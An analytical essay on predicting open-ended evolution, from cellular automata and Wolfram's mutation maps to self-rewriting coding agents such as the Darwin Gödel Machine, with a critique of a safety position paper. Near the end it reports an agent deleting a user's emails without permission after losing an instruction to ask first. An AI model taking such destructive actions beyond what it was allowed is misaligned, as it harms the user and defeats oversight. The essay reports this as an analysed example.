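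With an environment of eight cells and an organism of four, rules driven by the environment alone did better than state-dependent rules, at 11.54% against 2.94%. The advantage of state-dependent rules is therefore in how the share changes with size, and the statistics on that change cover only five widths.

An observer could have forecast the results of the random scheme without running it. Flipping every output with probability 1/2 amounts to choosing a new rule at random at each step. Once the row is all 0s or all 1s it stays uniform, and Adams and colleagues treat this as the end of the run. In a ring of three cells, every mixed row contains three different triples. The new rule makes the row uniform if it gives all three the same output, which happens with probability 1/4. A quarter of the starting rows are uniform, so the share of runs still mixed after eight steps should be (3/4)⁹,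 or about 7.5%. The measured figure was 7.42%.

The same reasoning applies to organisms that nobody has simulated. There are eight possible triples, so at any width the row becomes uniform with a probability of at least 2/256 per step. A run therefore lasts at most 128 steps on average, while the number of steps required for open-endedness doubles with each extra cell. At width 20, a run would have to last more than a million steps, and the chance of this is below 1 in 10³⁵⁰⁰. A short calculation is enough to find these statistics, even though nobody can forecast the successive rows of a random run.

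### Selection for long lifetimes

Wolfram (2025), in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, uses selection to change the rule. The main model has cells of three colours, and each new cell depends on three old ones. A rule's table of outcomes serves as its genes, and the pattern that grows from a single coloured cell serves as the organism. Fitness is the number of steps before the pattern dies out. Evolution proceeds as follows:

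1. Start with a rule under which every pattern dies at once.
2. Change one randomly chosen outcome in the table.
3. Keep the change if the new pattern lasts at least as long as the old one but still dies out. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This simple procedure found intricate patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps. The Wolfram Institute's online edition of *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* also compares 100 runs with different random mutations. Lifetimes kept growing, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the runs didn't seem to get permanently stuck. Someone who had seen some of these runs could expect the next one to follow the same general course, but couldn't predict when the jumps would come or which pattern would appear, because different runs reached long lifetimes in different ways.

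Many mutations during a plateau have no visible effect. One long-lived pattern used only 18 of the 26 outcomes that could change. Each of the other eight could take any of three colours, so 3⁸ = 6,561 rules produce the same pattern. These neutral changes matter because only some of the equivalent rules are a single mutation away from a longer-lived pattern.

Success also depends on the goal. When Wolfram selected for a lifetime of exactly 50, most runs got stuck at nearby values, although suitable rules exist. When he allowed four colours, which raised the number of possible rules from about 10¹² to about 10³⁸, most runs reached exactly 50.

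### Maps of every possible path

For smaller sets of rules, Wolfram could examine every possible course of evolution. The follow-up article of December 2024, the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, maps the following sets:

| Type of rule | Possible rules | Distinct patterns that die out | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, five-cell neighbourhood, symmetric | 524,288 | 77 | 65 |
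| Two colours, five-cell neighbourhood | 2,147,483,648 | 3,137 | 308 |
| Three colours, three-cell neighbourhood, symmetric | 129,140,163 | 14,778 | 2,194 |

In these maps, an arrow leads from one pattern to a longer-lived one if a single mutation can turn a rule that produces the first into a rule that produces the second. In the map for the second set of rules, evolution from a simple starting rule can reach about 2,400 patterns, and 984 of these are dead ends. Only 64 patterns lie on any path to the one that lasts 308 steps. Of the map's 606,081 paths, 1,260 (about 0.2%) lead to that pattern. When Wolfram counts equivalent rules separately, the share falls to about 0.007%.

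A forecaster with this map knows that a lineage that has left those 64 patterns will never reach the longest lifetime. She can also list the patterns that every path to a given target must pass through. The map also shows how hard it would be to reverse evolution. If selection starts to favour shorter lifetimes once the 308-step pattern has evolved, lineages can move through 345 patterns, most of which aren't on any path that led to the 308-step pattern.

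The maps also give probabilities. Suppose that 2% of the mutations to a rule lead to pattern A, 1% lead to pattern B, and the rest change nothing. If A and B are dead ends, two thirds of all lineages will finish at A and one third at B. Wolfram does this calculation for all the symmetric two-colour rules at once, which gives the expected frequency of every pattern after any number of mutations.

A forecaster can use this map to predict evolution without simulating any sequence of mutations, but building it takes far more work than following one lineage, because all 524,288 rules must be run first. The map then saves work for a forecaster who wants to know about many lineages or the odds of rare outcomes. The main three-colour model has about 2.5 trillion rules, too many for Wolfram to search easily, and mapping real genomes is infeasible.

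Fitness can be hard to determine. Deciding whether a pattern ever dies out resembles the halting problem, and an experimenter who stops too early may mistake a long-lived pattern for an endless one. Under one three-colour rule, the pattern died out after 10,863 steps, and under another it took 7,129 steps to settle into a six-step cycle.

### How much irreducibility explains

Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility explains both why evolution succeeds and why its products look so complicated. If the growth of a pattern is irreducible, there is no simple relation between a mutation and its effect, and the fitness of neighbouring rules looks random. Each rule in the main model has 52 possible mutations, and among so many apparently random results, at least one is likely to let evolution continue.

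The argument for why evolution produces complexity is that selection tests only a simple property, such as lifetime, and keeps any pattern that passes. Most rules with long lifetimes behave in complicated ways, so evolution usually finds a complicated one. An exhaustive search of the two-colour rules supports this argument. The patterns that last more than 100 steps are complicated whether or not evolution found them, so their complexity does not come from accidents of evolutionary history.

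Wolfram's explanation of this success is less secure, because he infers irreducibility from the lack of any visible mechanism and has not proved it for any of these rules. The automaton that computes powers of 3 also looks complicated, but it has a shortcut. One of the evolved patterns even develops a blade-shaped region whose two edges move at constant speeds until they meet, so once the blade has formed, its remaining lifetime can be calculated from its width.

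Another of Wolfram's experiments suggests that irreducibility may not be necessary. He assigned random fitness values to the points of an abstract grid and let evolution move between neighbouring points towards higher fitness. It soon got stuck in two dimensions, but adding dimensions made it easier to find a way up. The points don't compute anything, so many directions and irregular fitness values are enough to make progress easier. Irreducibility is one possible source of that irregularity. Wolfram adds that evolution needs some regularity in the fitness values to find the highest ones, but he doesn't measure how much.

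### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Nobody can map every path open to a self-improving coding agent, so the evidence comes from a small number of expensive runs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests replace the proofs of Schmidhuber's original design. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), each iteration works like this:

1. The program picks a parent from its archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
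2. The parent examines logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The changes affect the agent's instructions, tools and working methods, but not its underlying language model or the procedure for choosing parents. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems in Python, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could edit files more precisely, and made several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

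Both self-improvement and the archive contributed to these gains. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When each agent could only modify the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

Some of the gains carried over to other language models and tasks. The agent that evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also outscored the original when run with o3-mini (33% against 23%) and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59.5% against 19%). Someone who expected the changes to help would have been right both times, but the gain with o3-mini would have been a poor guide to the size of the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original.

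Predicting which agents would have successful descendants was harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang, Hu and colleagues nevertheless assume that an agent with a higher score is also better at improving itself, because the benchmark and self-improvement are both programming tasks.

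### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this assumption. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the machine as identifying a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. The machine therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

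Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the formula. If a clade has solved s tasks and failed f, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose average here is

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. A clade's draws vary less as it accumulates results, so the program explores clades with few results and returns often to successful ones.

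Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children solve 2 each. Its clade has solved 10 of 30, which gives an average draw of 0.34. Agent B solves 4, but its children solve 7 and 8, so its clade has solved 19 of 30 and its average draw is 0.63. The program will usually pick B, even though A itself solved more tasks.

This method estimates an agent's potential by extrapolating from descendants that have already run, not by analyzing the agent's code. For a new agent with no results, s and f are both 0, so every draw between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever its code contains. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run productivity of every clade would be enough to imitate an ideal Gödel machine, but that productivity depends on descendants that don't exist yet.

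The later Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley–Gödel method of choosing parents but gives an agent more evidence before it edits itself. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its failure at a task with another agent's attempt. With a fixed Qwen model, this raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. When Liu and colleagues moved the evolved agent to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without further evolution, it scored 96.9%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

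Liu and colleagues also simulated the process with a simple mathematical model. An agent has L features, d of which are wrong, and each task needs k particular features to be right. The chance of solving a task is then

((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

If 20 features out of 100 are wrong and a task needs three, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%. With 10 wrong, it is about 73%. In the simulations, agents that compared attempts improved faster than those that looked at one failure at a time, as long as comparison made it easier to identify a wrong feature. Experiments with real agents gave the same result. We can therefore use the model to forecast which method will do better without forecasting any agent's code. However, the model assumes that a perfect agent exists and that progress means getting closer to it, so the simulated process ends when every feature is right.

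### Forecasting an edit before running it

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tested whether the text of a proposed edit to an agent helps forecast the edit's effect. Before each run, they made 96 edits and tested each edited agent four times on 16 tasks. They converted the text of every edit into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, which they reduced to eight by random projection. They then fitted a linear formula to estimate an edited agent's score from these eight numbers and its parent's score. At each of the next 24 steps, they used the formula to rank eight new edits and ran only the agent with the top-ranked edit.

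The forecasts were weak. On edits left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings was only 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Choosing by these forecasts still gave the highest average scores, in percent of tasks solved:

| Basis for choosing | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
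|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Parent's score | 85.3 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 23.0 |
| Huxley–Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Parent's score and text of the edit | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o scored 2.8 points higher when the search used the text as well as the parent's score than when it used the score alone (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 5.0). The lead over Huxley–Gödel selection was 1.9 points (interval −0.9 to 4.7) and may be due to chance. Each figure is an average over 12 runs on tasks not used in the search, and all three search methods had the same testing budget.

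The first step is a cleaner test because all eight edits have the same parent, so the formula can distinguish them only by their text. The edit it chose scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher on average than the first edit proposed. The text therefore provides some information about the outcome before the edited agent runs.

The low correlations aren't evidence of irreducibility, because eight numbers from a random projection preserve little of an edit's content, and a better forecaster might read the code itself. The measured scores also vary from test to test, so even a forecaster who knew the true quality of every edit would not match them perfectly. However, preparing the formula on Polyglot used about 7,700 of the 9,280 tests available to each run, and the formula only helps to choose among edits already proposed.

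### "Intrinsically unpredictable"

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a much stronger claim, that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". They base it on the definition of novelty by Hughes and colleagues, in which an observer who has stopped learning will always find some later artifact harder to predict. Their argument isn't a result about computability, and it doesn't mention universality, the halting problem or the number of steps a forecast takes.

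Sheth and colleagues add the assumption that a worse prediction assigns a lower probability to what actually happens. They conclude that future artifacts will always include some that are less predictable than earlier ones. This follows only because they define an open-ended system as one that is unpredictable in this way. The conclusion is no reason to think that a particular system, such as a coding agent, meets that definition.

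Even for a system that does, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts artifact T with an average error of 1 − t/T:

| Artifacts seen | Error for artifact 1,000 | Error for artifact 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The errors rise from left to right, so the system is novel, and fall from top to bottom, so it is learnable. It therefore counts as open-ended, yet an observer who keeps watching can predict the next artifact almost perfectly. The definition doesn't require large errors even for the distant future. If every error in the table were a thousand times smaller, the system would still be open-ended, and no prediction would be off by more than 0.001.

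Sheth and colleagues worry that dangerous artifacts may follow ones that look safe today. This can happen, but novelty doesn't imply it, and they acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply loss of alignment. Fixed limits make some safety forecasts possible whatever an agent writes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, every agent runs in an isolated environment under a strict time limit.

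One of the paper's real examples is an agent called OpenClaw, which began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The incident shows that agents with long-running tasks can fail in unexpected ways, but the cause was lost information rather than endless novelty. The paper's practical advice, which includes continuous monitoring and repeated safety tests, makes sense even if open-ended systems are only hard to predict, not impossible.

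In an earlier paper, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman treat the predictability of open-ended search as a question for experiment. They accept that small changes at the start of a search can have large and unexpected consequences, but suggest that such searches may also contain higher-level regularities that form "predictable and exploitable attractors", outcomes that many different runs approach. Clune was later one of the two senior authors on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper.

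Ecoffet and colleagues find support for both possibilities in biology. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so an evolving population can respond reliably to selection for a chosen trait. But interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone wrong. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, and the toads did great ecological damage without affecting the pest.

One proposed experiment is to run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar results, the state at the time of copying largely determines the outcome. If they diverge, later random events matter more. Repeating the experiment with copies from different times would show when an outcome becomes settled.

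Researchers can already answer this question for small automata by using Wolfram's maps. If an experimenter copies a lineage while it is at one of the 64 patterns that can lead to the longest lifetime, some copies may reach that lifetime and others may not. Once the lineage has left those patterns, no copy will reach it.
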